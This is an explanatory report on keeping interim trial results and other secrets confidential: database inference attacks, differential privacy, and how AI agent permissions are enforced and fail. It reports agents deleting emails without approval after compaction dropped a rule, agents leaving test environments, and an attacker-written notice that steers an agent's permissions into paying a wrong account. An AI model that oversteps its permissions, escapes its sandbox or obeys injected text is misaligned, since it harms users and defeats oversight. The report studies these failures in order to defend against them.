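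Pooled data reveal the most when outsiders have good information about the control treatment, for example from several earlier trials in similar patients. *Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, 2018) gives the example of an advanced cancer for which past evidence suggests that 15% of control patients will survive two years. People will conclude that the drug works if pooled survival halfway through the trial is 25%, and that it doesn't if the figure is 10%. With equal arms, those totals would imply survival of 35% and 5% on the drug. Fleming and colleagues point out that people may act on such an impression, and so damage the trial, whether or not it is correct.

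They object to the habit of presenting pooled outcomes in the open sessions of committee meetings, from which the figures have reached sponsors, investigators and even investors. They think pooled outcomes should be shared outside the committee only with people who need them to protect patients or the trial, and with as few of those people as possible. They accept several such needs, such as checking whether the trial is large enough. They also have little concern about sharing pooled measurements whose response to the drug is already well documented. If everyone knows how much a drug lowers blood pressure, investigators learn nothing new from the pooled blood pressure about whether the drug prevents strokes, but they can use it to detect that patients are not taking their tablets.

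The survey of professional views on interim results found that common practice is looser. The FDA's version of the ICH text also recommends using pooled, blinded data to adjust the sample size when planners have misjudged something other than the treatment effect, such as how much patients vary. It advises against letting the sponsor see summaries that separate the arms, unless the sponsor has a compelling reason.

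The variation among patients also contains a trace of the effect. Maeda, Hattori and Friede (2026), in *Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation Accounting for Uncertainty in Mid-Trial Estimation*, give the formula. When the arms are equal and not too small, it is approximately:

pooled variance ≈ variance within each arm + (treatment effect)² ÷ 4

If the drug moves one arm's average away from the other's, the variance of the combined group rises. In the blood-pressure trial, the variance within each arm is 100, and an effect of 2.8 mmHg adds about 2. But an estimate of the variance from 200 patients is typically off by around 10%, so nobody could detect the increase. Even if they could, they couldn't tell whether the drug had helped or harmed, because the formula squares the effect.

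This kind of arithmetic could settle most of the disagreement about pooled data, case by case. A pooled variance reveals almost nothing about the treatment effect unless the effect is enormous. But if doctors know from experience how many patients would have died without the drug, a pooled death rate can reveal a great deal, and it is sensible to share that rate only with people who need it.

### Subtracting one answer from another

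Statisticians who publish figures from confidential databases have the same problem. They want to release totals and averages without revealing anything about individuals, but someone can combine two figures that are harmless on their own and learn about one person.

Suppose a department has ten employees with an average salary of 50,000. An eleventh joins, and the average becomes 52,000. The total has risen from 500,000 to 572,000, so the newcomer earns 72,000. This method is called differencing, and here it uses two averages that are ordinary management figures.

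*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that users can easily get round an obvious defence, which is to refuse any question about a small group. Suppose a database of 100 hospital employees answers only questions about groups of 10 to 90 people, so it refuses to give a user the chief pharmacist's salary. The user then picks an unrelated characteristic that splits the staff roughly in half, such as being born between January and June, and asks for four totals.

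| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Born January to June | 2,510,000 |
| Born July to December | 2,490,000 |
| Born January to June, or chief pharmacist | 2,510,000 |
| Born July to December, or chief pharmacist | 2,580,000 |

The first two totals add up to 5,000,000, the whole payroll. The last two add up to 5,090,000, because the chief pharmacist is in both groups and everyone else is in only one. The difference, 90,000, is the pharmacist's salary. Every group contained about half the staff, so the size rule never applied. The birthday question is the tracker, and the user can reuse it for anyone else she can describe.

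Another defence is to make each answer slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim, in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), proved that small errors are not enough if the user can ask many questions. In their setting, each person has a secret yes or no, such as whether a patient has a disease. The user picks random groups and asks how many people in each have a yes. She then looks for a list of yeses and noes, one for each person, that fits all the approximate answers.

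Such a list must be nearly correct, because two lists that disagree about many people will usually give noticeably different counts for some of the groups. For *n* people, the typical difference is around √*n*. Errors well below √*n* can't hide this difference, so with enough answers, every list that is badly wrong can be ruled out. With 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, so counts that are off by 5 or 10 would not protect the patients. Dinur and Nissim also showed that a computer can find a suitable list efficiently, without trying every possibility.

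The US Census Bureau tried this kind of attack on its own published tables from the 2010 census. It reconstructed individual records, and 46% of them exactly matched the confidential data on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper, two population researchers, replied that many such matches would have occurred by chance, so the figure overstates the danger to real people. Their criticism is about how much harm the attack could do and doesn't affect the theorem.

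### A limit on the total

Because leaks add up across answers, a limit on each answer is not enough. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, developed a way to limit the total, now called differential privacy. It requires random noise in the answers, and it compares two databases that differ in one person's record. For every possible set of answers *S*:

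probability of *S* with her record ≤ e^ε × probability of *S* without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, any answer is at most about 10.5% more likely with one database than with the other. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record is in the database, seeing the answer can't justify raising that estimate above 52.5%, whatever else the observer knows. Adding noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε, here 10, can give a count this protection.

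The privacy losses from separate answers add up predictably. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1, which could raise an observer's confidence from 50% to 73%. Fifty such answers could raise it to 99%. An institution therefore limits the total and stops answering when users reach that limit. It also has to count everyone who might share answers as one user, because otherwise several people could each reach the limit and combine what they learn.

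Differential privacy protects individuals, not the overall pattern, so it would not keep an interim result secret. In the tamoxifen trial, the committee's first comparison showed 70 breast cancers on placebo and 36 on tamoxifen. With ε = 0.5 for each count, the added noise would typically be about 2, so the published figures might be 72 and 35. Readers could not tell from these figures whether a particular woman had developed cancer, but they could still see that there were fewer cancers on tamoxifen. Hiding that difference would take so much noise that the figures would be useless.

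A sponsor could still use the idea of a budget by listing everything that outsiders will learn, including the new sample size, each "continue", the pooled event rate and the drug orders, and estimating what they reveal together. Suppose a sponsor announces one of two sample sizes and then says "continue" or "stop" at each of up to three later looks. The trial can stop at any of the three looks or run to the end. With two possible sizes, that makes eight outcomes, so the announcements can reveal at most 3 bits. This measure is crude, but it counts the announcements together, whereas reviewers who considered each one separately would probably approve them all.

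### Why permission for each item is not enough

Permissions usually apply to one file, field or query at a time, but whether a fact is dangerous can depend on what else the reader knows. Someone who sees only the average salary of eleven people learns no one's salary, while someone who also has the average for ten of them can calculate the eleventh person's. A label on either figure cannot capture this risk, because the calculation requires both.

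In a blinded drug trial, an AI agent might have permission to read both side-effect reports and outcome scores, neither of which includes treatment assignments. If the drug causes distinctive side effects, as MDMA does, the agent can sort patients into probable drug and probable placebo groups and compare their scores, which gives it an approximate interim result. The MDMA trial's organisers kept outcome scores in a separate database for much the same reason. Commenting on the ICH draft, a group of European pharmaceutical statisticians suggested restricting or scrambling the database field that records a patient's treatment and any other field from which the sponsor could deduce it.

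An institution could instead record what each agent has read and withhold any item that would complete a deduction. This is better than checking items in isolation, but the record doesn't include what the model learned in training, such as the usual death rate on a control treatment, or what other agents have told it.

Refusals can also reveal secrets. Suppose the system has disclosed that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carl is 90,000, and a user then asks for the highest between Ana and Ben. If the answer is also 90,000, the system can give it without exposing Carl's salary. If the answer is lower, Carl must earn 90,000, so the system refuses, and the user learns Carl's salary from the refusal. To avoid this, the system has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the answer, which means refusing many harmless questions too.

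### Classifying a compilation

Facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must itself meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. For example, a list of delivery dates, a contractor's job advertisement and a map of a base might each be public, but a document combining them could show when and where a weapon will be ready.

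Officials can abuse this reasoning, because almost any fact might complete somebody's puzzle. Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) criticised American courts for accepting such arguments with too little scrutiny. An institution that applied the idea to every file would leave its agents with nothing to work with. The order's requirement that a combination reveal a specific additional relationship is a useful restraint, because officials must identify what would be revealed.

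The rule also works only if someone notices the compilation. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and said he had pieced the design together from public documents and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information from somebody else.

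Officials could read Morland's manuscript before publication. An AI agent that retrieves twenty unclassified files for a routine report also makes a compilation, but it does this in its context, where no classification officer reviews the result.

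## How are the permissions of AI agents set today, and where have they failed?

An institution can limit what an agent knows or passes on in several ways. The weakest is to instruct the agent not to share certain information. The strongest is to label every piece of data and have software check the labels before the agent can send anything. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, falls in between because it relies mainly on the access rights of the person using it.

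### Written instructions

A drug company could write in an agent's instructions that it must never mention treatment assignments to an assessor. This takes almost no work, and it can cover behaviour that is hard to capture in a software rule, such as hinting. But the assignments are still in the agent's context, and the agent has to recognise every time that the rule applies.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well careful instructions prevent an agent from leaking private information. In its simulations, an agent held private facts about one person, such as a diagnosis, and someone else tried to obtain them. One set of instructions, which an earlier project had refined through repeated rounds of simulated attack, told the agent to check who was asking, request the person's consent and wait for the answer. The agent leaked at most 3% of the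 private facts under the kinds of attack used to refine the instructions. Under three new kinds, it leaked between 44% and 76%, often because it did not recognise that anyone was asking for information.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock accepts that instructions help shape an agent's behaviour but says they should never be used to enforce limits on access, because an agent can be talked into ignoring them.

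### Rules that disappear from long contexts

An instruction can also disappear from the context. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context nears that limit, the surrounding software usually has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary is meant to keep the task going, so it tends to record what remains to be done and leave out what the user has forbidden.

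Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarized. Afterwards, when the user asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after the summary cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In a wider test with 15 instructions, summaries kept 17% of them on average.

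Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that seven models never broke a rule while it was in full view, but broke it in 30% of runs after their context was summarized. Rules in the system message, a block of standing instructions that software usually keeps word for word, remained as effective as before. The models broke the same rules 33 to 50 percentage points more often when the rules came from a user, a stored memory or a tool.

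The content of the rule mattered too. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A rule against telling an assessor which arm a patient is in belongs with the company-specific ones, because a model that has lost the rule has little reason to treat the assignment as a secret.

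In Chen's tests, software that reinserted the rule after every summary brought violations back to zero. This takes little effort and is worth doing, though the 13 sessions in the inbox test suggest that a visible rule is still only an instruction, which an agent may not follow. Reinserting the rule matters most in long tasks, which go through many summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes programming tasks in which the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more.

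The notes that agents keep between sessions have a similar weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of software that merges and rewrites these notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, a note kept a claim but lost the limits on how that claim could be used. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the software stored a separate authority label with each note.

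### The user's account, roles and attributes

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search only the files that its user already has permission to view. Software checks this permission for each file, so a cleverly worded prompt cannot bypass it. In principle, an employee cannot learn anything through Copilot that she could not have found by opening the files herself.

The problem is how much she had access to. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the usual causes of such oversharing: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

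Michael Bargury, a founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no figures, and Zenity sells protection against this, but his explanation is convincing. Companies had relied on curious employees giving up after a while, and "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software company CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. This figure doesn't measure how often Copilot has leaked such data.

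Even when permissions are well maintained, a user's account can allow more access than a particular task needs. For example, a physician may have the right to look up a trial patient's treatment in an emergency, and an agent that uses her account to draft a newsletter inherits that right.

An institution can instead give the agent its own, narrower rights. Role-based rules grant access by job, so recruitment agents get the entry criteria but not the randomisation list. Attribute-based rules add conditions, such as which trial the agent is working on or whether the trial has ended. BNY applies this kind of restriction by confining each copy of a digital employee to one team. Such rules can implement need-to-know quite closely, but they do not stop an agent from combining pieces of information it is allowed to read, or control what it does with them afterwards.

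### Filtering documents before retrieval

Software can also keep certain documents out of an agent's context even when the user is allowed to open them. In Microsoft's products, staff attach a sensitivity label to a file or email, and an administrator writes a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Both the label and the rule are needed, and Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" without any Copilot rule covering that label.

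In January 2026 the filter failed at organisations that had done both, and Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails from users' Sent and Drafts folders despite rules against it. Microsoft blamed an error in the code, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. It identified the problem on 21 January and began to roll out a fix in early February. According to TahawulTech, the notice also appeared on a support dashboard for staff of England's National Health Service, which told BBC News that no patient information had been exposed.

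Microsoft responded that users had seen only information they were already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* called this true but irrelevant, because the rules governed what the AI could process. The objection matters most to an institution that withholds facts from an agent to keep the agent's work unbiased, which would have lost that protection even though no employee learned anything new.

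A working filter can still reveal that confidential material exists. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the repaired Copilot Chat with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot withheld the content, but its reply confirmed that an internal message about the project existed and was sensitive. If the project were a takeover, that confirmation alone might be enough for a trader to act on.

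Other settings only make documents harder to find. *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a test in which two specialists hid a site containing two Word documents from Microsoft's search and from Copilot. An ordinary search found nothing, but an agent built with Copilot Studio, a different Microsoft tool, still found a hidden file because the account had full access to it throughout.

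*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes two security flaws that researchers found in Copilot, one in 2025 and one in 2026, that could have let attackers steal data. Agents sometimes get past technical barriers themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments.

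### Credentials limited to one task

Silverlock would give each agent a digital credential that covers one task and expires with it. A credential might allow an agent to read three named tables for ten minutes, and software would refuse everything else. Someone writes a template of rights for each kind of task in advance. When a person starts a task, the agent gets only the rights in the template that the person also has, and it cannot add to them later. This limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen credential, but the agent could still read a secret in one of the three tables. The paper describes a design and reports no test results.

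Templates are hard to write for agents that do varied work. A program called Progent instead has a model derive the permissions from the user's request. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that automatic summaries of an agent's earlier context undermine this approach. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, but in all 1,108 summaries recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as though the user had written it. A summary also contains material from documents, so a stranger's text can end up setting the agent's permissions.

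In one test, a user gives the agent her landlord's bank account and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account. After the agent summarizes the notice, she asks it to pay the rent. Permissions derived from her words never allowed a payment to the notice's account. Permissions derived from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and still did in 59% of cases when a newer model wrote them. An agent acting on such permissions paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

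The proposed remedy authenticates the user's words when they arrive and gives only those words to the program that writes permissions, while the agent continues to work from the summary. In 40 runs under attack, none of the attacker's actions succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did when the summary was moved out of the user's place without this check. The check can't verify the account if the user says to pay whatever account the notice gives, because her words don't specify one. The tests also used replayed sessions, not a live product.

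Fixing the permissions at the first request would also avoid the problem, but with fixed permissions agents completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when Progent derived new permissions each time. In October 2026, OpenAI made a related change so that the program that reviews Codex's actions no longer treats a summary as the user's words.

The same confusion could affect permission to read data. If a summary mentions a colleague's suggestion to "check the outcome data", a program like Progent might treat the suggestion as an instruction and grant access.

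### Levels and walls

Computer scientists worked out rules for combining access and secrecy long before language models. In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, designed a model for US Air Force computers that held files at several levels of secrecy. It has two main rules:

- A user may read a file only if her level is at least as high as the file's.
- A user may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as her own.

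The second rule prevents secrets from passing to lower levels, whether through carelessness or through a malicious program running under a user's name. It even stops a general from writing an unclassified memo while she is logged in at the secret level. An agent needs such a rule because anything in its context may influence what it writes. Shim and colleagues prove that their software check, which intercepts everything an agent tries to send, obeys a version of this rule as long as the part that judges content makes no mistakes.

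Levels alone would not work for the five agents in the invented drug trial. The supply agent knows the assignments but not the outcomes, and the safety-review agent knows how patients are doing but not their assignments, so neither ranks above the other. The full Bell-LaPadula model handles this by adding categories, such as "assignments" and "outcomes", to the levels, but somebody still has to decide in advance which categories each agent gets.

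In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash published a model in which access depends on what a person has already read. They called it the Chinese Wall, after the partitions in financial firms. In the model, a firm sorts its files by client and groups competing clients together. A new consultant may open any client's file. Once she has read one bank's file, the software blocks her from opening rival banks' files, but she can still open an oil company's.

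Brewer and Nash's model also restricts writing. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and an oil company, and a second works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, the second can read them there. The model therefore bars anyone who has read confidential files from two companies from writing to either company's files.

The Chinese Wall suits agents that serve several clients, such as a regulator's agent that reviews applications from competing drug companies, because no client outranks another and an agent can start with any of them. Software can also keep an exact list of what the agent has retrieved, while a firm can only guess what a consultant has overheard.

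The wall is also easier to maintain for agents than for people. A consultant can't forget what she learned at Bank A, so her firm can't assign her to Bank B for as long as that information matters. An institution can delete an agent's context and start again within seconds, but this works only if the new context contains no notes or summaries from the old one and nobody has trained the model on the first client's files.

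Silverlock proposes a mechanism similar to the wall, called the "trust ratchet". When an agent asks for protected data, the software removes some of the agent's other abilities, such as sending messages outside the company, before releasing the data. The agent gets those abilities back only in a newly authorised task. The software also checks any memory that a new task inherits, and if nobody has classified that memory, the task starts with restrictions.

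### Separate contexts

Two copies of a model can divide a job so that the one that acts never has the confidential text in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that works this way. FIDES stores sensitive tool results under names such as "email 1", and the main model can pass the results on without reading them. To forward three emails, it needs only their names. If it needs to know whether one of them contains a meeting request, a second, isolated model reads the emails and returns yes or no.

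Keeping the text out of the main model's context is the only dependable way to stop it from influencing that model's work. The answer passed between the copies still carries information, so FIDES can limit the form of that answer. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, while a free-text summary could reveal almost anything.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity, and software blocks any output or action that depends on data the recipient is not allowed to see. Costa and colleagues describe one version in which each label is a list of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both.

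The software can't determine which parts of the context influenced a sentence, so it gives every output the combined label of everything in the context. Before the agent sends anything, the software checks that each recipient is on the list.

In the invented trial, the supply agent asked the statistics agent how many packs to order for the second year and learned that a small order would be enough. The exchange would go differently with labels.

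| What enters or leaves the statistics agent's context | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| The supply agent's question | All five agents and the DMC |
| The list of packs and assignments | Supply agent, statistics agent, DMC |
| Patients' outcomes | Safety-review agent, statistics agent, DMC |
| The comparison of the arms | Statistics agent, DMC |
| The reply, "a small order will be enough" | Statistics agent, DMC |

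The supply agent isn't on the last list, so the software blocks the reply. The software checks what the sending agent has read, not what the reply says, so it would also have blocked "order as many as you can". The block therefore reveals nothing about the result.

The supply agent still needs a number. A fresh copy of the statistics agent could calculate one from the protocol and the recruitment totals, which all five agents may read, and the software would let that number through. If the trial stops early, the company will have bought packs it doesn't need.

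The next step shows how labels can spread too far. The supply agent has read the list of packs and assignments, so its purchase order inherits the list's label. The investor-communications agent is not allowed to read the list, so the software would also keep the order out of the purchasing records that this agent uses. To do business, the company has to approve an exception, such as releasing the total number of packs without the label. Someone has to work out whether each exception is reasonable. This one is reasonable only because the first block kept the interim result out of the order.

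Labels also can't easily stop an agent's actions from revealing what it has read. Costa and colleagues point out that their system controls the data an agent passes on but not what an observer can infer from its choices. If the statistics agent sees a worrying result and schedules an extra meeting of the monitoring committee, anyone with access to the calendar can infer something about the result. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret.

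### A question with a forbidden condition

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a system from JPMorgan's AI researchers, addresses a kind of question that would defeat permissions on individual answers. Alice is allowed to see her own salary and the salary of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks an agent to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either figure, but from the one she receives she can work out whether Charlie earns more than 100,000.

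AgentCrypt prevents this by applying the rule of common readers to everything that went into the answer. Charlie's salary was part of the calculation, so software outside the model encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to see all three salaries can open it. Alice gets a message she cannot read, whatever Charlie earns.

The encryption also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. In another example, an agent confuses an employee called Aron with one called Aaron and sends Aaron's salary to Aron's manager. She can't read it because she doesn't have the key that belongs to Aaron's manager.

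In 914 test scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly at least 84% of the time, and the system preserved privacy every time. Privacy could hold even when an agent reasoned incorrectly, because the encryption works independently of the model's reasoning. However, someone must first have attached the right policy to each salary.

Applied strictly, the rule would also block harmless statistics, such as an industry-wide average. AgentCrypt therefore lets institutions approve particular calculations whose results more people may see. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem of differencing between two approved averages.

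### What the checks cost

Strict checks stop some legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured this on 97 simulated office tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The figures are the percentages of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
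| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In return, the number of successful attacks fell from 152 to zero. GPT-4o is an old model, and some of its failures came from confusing the names of stored results. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better still. But better models won't recover all the lost tasks, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids in case an attacker wrote the file. Most of the losses in this test came from such protection against untrusted text, so a partition meant only to keep secrets might block more tasks or fewer.

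Shim and colleagues designed their software check to keep information secret. In the main test, it cut leaks from 52.2% under the refined instructions to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% under the best instruction-only defence. Part of the check is a separate model that compares each outgoing message with the protected records, and it sometimes misses a paraphrase. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, leaks stayed low but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

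The software check did worst when agents should have shared the information. In scenarios rewritten so that the request was legitimate and the person concerned would agree if asked, agents with instruction-only defences shared the information in 61% to 86% of cases. Agents with the software check shared it in only 33%, partly because they asked for consent less often.

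## Do AI agents keep confidential what they have been given?

Some jobs require an agent to know confidential information. The interim-statistics agent in the invented drug trial can't prepare the comparison of the arms without seeing it, and a DMC member can't protect patients without it. Unless software checks everything such an agent sends, the institution depends on the agent's judgement about what to pass on. Sidney Gilman, the committee chairman in the bapineuzumab case, was also authorised to see the results he gave to an investor.

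### When a disclosure is improper

Most experiments on this question rely on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the theory describes a flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms or purpose of sending it. Changing any one of these can make a proper flow improper. The trial's statistician may send the death totals for each arm to the DMC, but not to the sponsor's finance director. A safety reviewer may learn a patient's treatment to judge a serious side effect, but not to write a newsletter.

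Early tests mostly asked models questions about such cases. In ConfAIde, first published in 2023, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens, from 2024, had models act as agents and found substantial leakage even when their instructions stressed privacy. PrivacyChecker, a 2025 project, found that models recognised sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions, as Ogundoyin and Ikram report in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026). Asking an agent whether a fact is confidential therefore reveals little about whether the agent will protect it, so an institution has to watch what the agent does with the fact.

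### Office tasks

Fu and colleagues wrote 125 office scenarios to test whether AI agents keep information confidential. In each one, an agent searches emails, chats and meeting notes and then sends someone a message, such as a report to a superior or a proposal to another company. In the standard version, the search turns up four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. In a negotiation, for example, the agent should not reveal the price at which its side would walk away.

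The table shows six of the nine models they tested.

| Model | Tasks with at least one improper disclosure | Confidential items disclosed | Needed items delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

GPT-5 withheld almost nine in ten confidential items but disclosed something it shouldn't have in more than a quarter of the tasks. The first column matters most for a secret like an interim result, because a single disclosure is enough to compromise it.

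DeepSeek-R1 kept the most secrets but left out nearly half of what its recipients needed. Across all the models, those that delivered more of the needed information also tended to leak more, but the link is loose. GPT-4.1 delivered about as much as Grok-3 and leaked in half as many tasks, so an agent doesn't have to leak a lot to be useful.

Agents disclosed more when they wrote to superiors than to subordinates, and generally least when they wrote to people outside the company. This is a problem for a clinical trial, where the firewall has to keep interim results from the sponsor's own senior staff, who are the most likely to ask for them.

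Ordinary requests increased leaks. GPT-5 leaked substantially more when the user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough answer. The share of tasks with an improper disclosure nearly doubled when the user also listed places to look without first checking them for confidential material, and the agent delivered less of what the recipient needed. Leaks also became more common with more items per task and with longer documents, so a real archive might produce more leaks than these scenarios did.

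The exact rates are less reliable than the comparisons. The scenarios were synthetic, and GPT-5.2 wrote most of the material, simulated the office software and judged the results. Human annotators agreed with the labels "needed" and "confidential" in 82.5% to 95% of cases, so some of the recorded leaks were probably messages a sensible employee would have sent. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available. But disputed labels can't easily explain why the same model leaked more when its user asked it to be thorough.

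### Instructions, training and stronger models

Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of tasks with an improper disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of needed items delivered from 93% to 81%. Fu and colleagues got a slightly better tradeoff by telling the agent to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before acting. With that instruction, the agent made improper disclosures in 22.1% of tasks and delivered 85% of the needed items.

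Withholding too much can be as harmful as disclosing too much. A statistics agent that kept deaths from the DMC because health data are sensitive would defeat the committee's purpose. Shim and colleagues' software check also erred toward withholding too much. An agent that never answers would get a perfect score on a test that counts only leaks, so institutions need to measure both errors.

More reasoning helped GPT-5 only slightly. Among the three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models delivered more of what recipients needed but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes miss a secret buried in a long transcript, while large ones find it and put more weight on satisfying the user. They didn't test this explanation, and they note that in earlier work on simpler tasks, larger models leaked less.

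Training models to judge what they should disclose looks more promising. A chapter of *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning correctly about which disclosures suit the context. About 700 synthetic examples were enough to substantially reduce improper disclosure on the PrivacyLens benchmark while keeping the model useful. However, nobody in that benchmark is trying to extract the secret, as an investor phoning a DMC member would be. *Loyal Agents* describes training for that harder case, in which the other side probes for information it can use against the person the agent represents.

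Most of these tests also give the agent a single decision to make. *Loose Lips* (2026) instead studies how information leaks over a long conversation between two agents that both remember private facts about their users. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that in such conversations, an agent disclosed the protected fact 26% of the time when a scripted turn asked it to confirm something, but less than 3% of the time with other kinds of turn, such as a handover or small talk.

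### Messages and notes that no person reads

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent another agent a patient's complete medical record while preparing an appointment confirmation. The confirmation itself leaked nothing, so anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

They built 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work to measure how often this happens. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 pieces of private information, of which the task required three. Five models attempted each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. If any unneeded piece appeared in an answer, a message or the shared memory, it counted as a leak.

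| Model | Runs with a leak in the final answer (pair) | Runs with a leak in messages between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

The shared memory contained a leak in 46.7% of runs. Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final answer, from 43.2% of runs with a single agent to 27.2% with two. But in 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the messages or memory contained a leak and the final answer did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as 41.7% of violations, which understates their result, because only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere. An auditor who read only final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak.

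Working logs were no better, since in a smaller sample all five models put unnecessary private details into them in more than 60% of scenarios.

This definition of a leak is strict, but it is right for a blinded trial, where the safety-review agent must not receive the information the supply agent holds, even though both work for the same company. Outside such a trial, a hospital manager might call many of these messages untidy rather than improper, because they went to another agent working on the same task for the same institution and perhaps no unauthorised person saw them.

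The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test of four popular frameworks (the software that connects agents to each other), messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated attacks in half of their main scenarios, but their own breakdown shows almost the same rates with and without attacks, so something else must explain it, perhaps the choice of scenarios. The models also date from 2024. Messages leaked more than answers did for every model and in every field of work.

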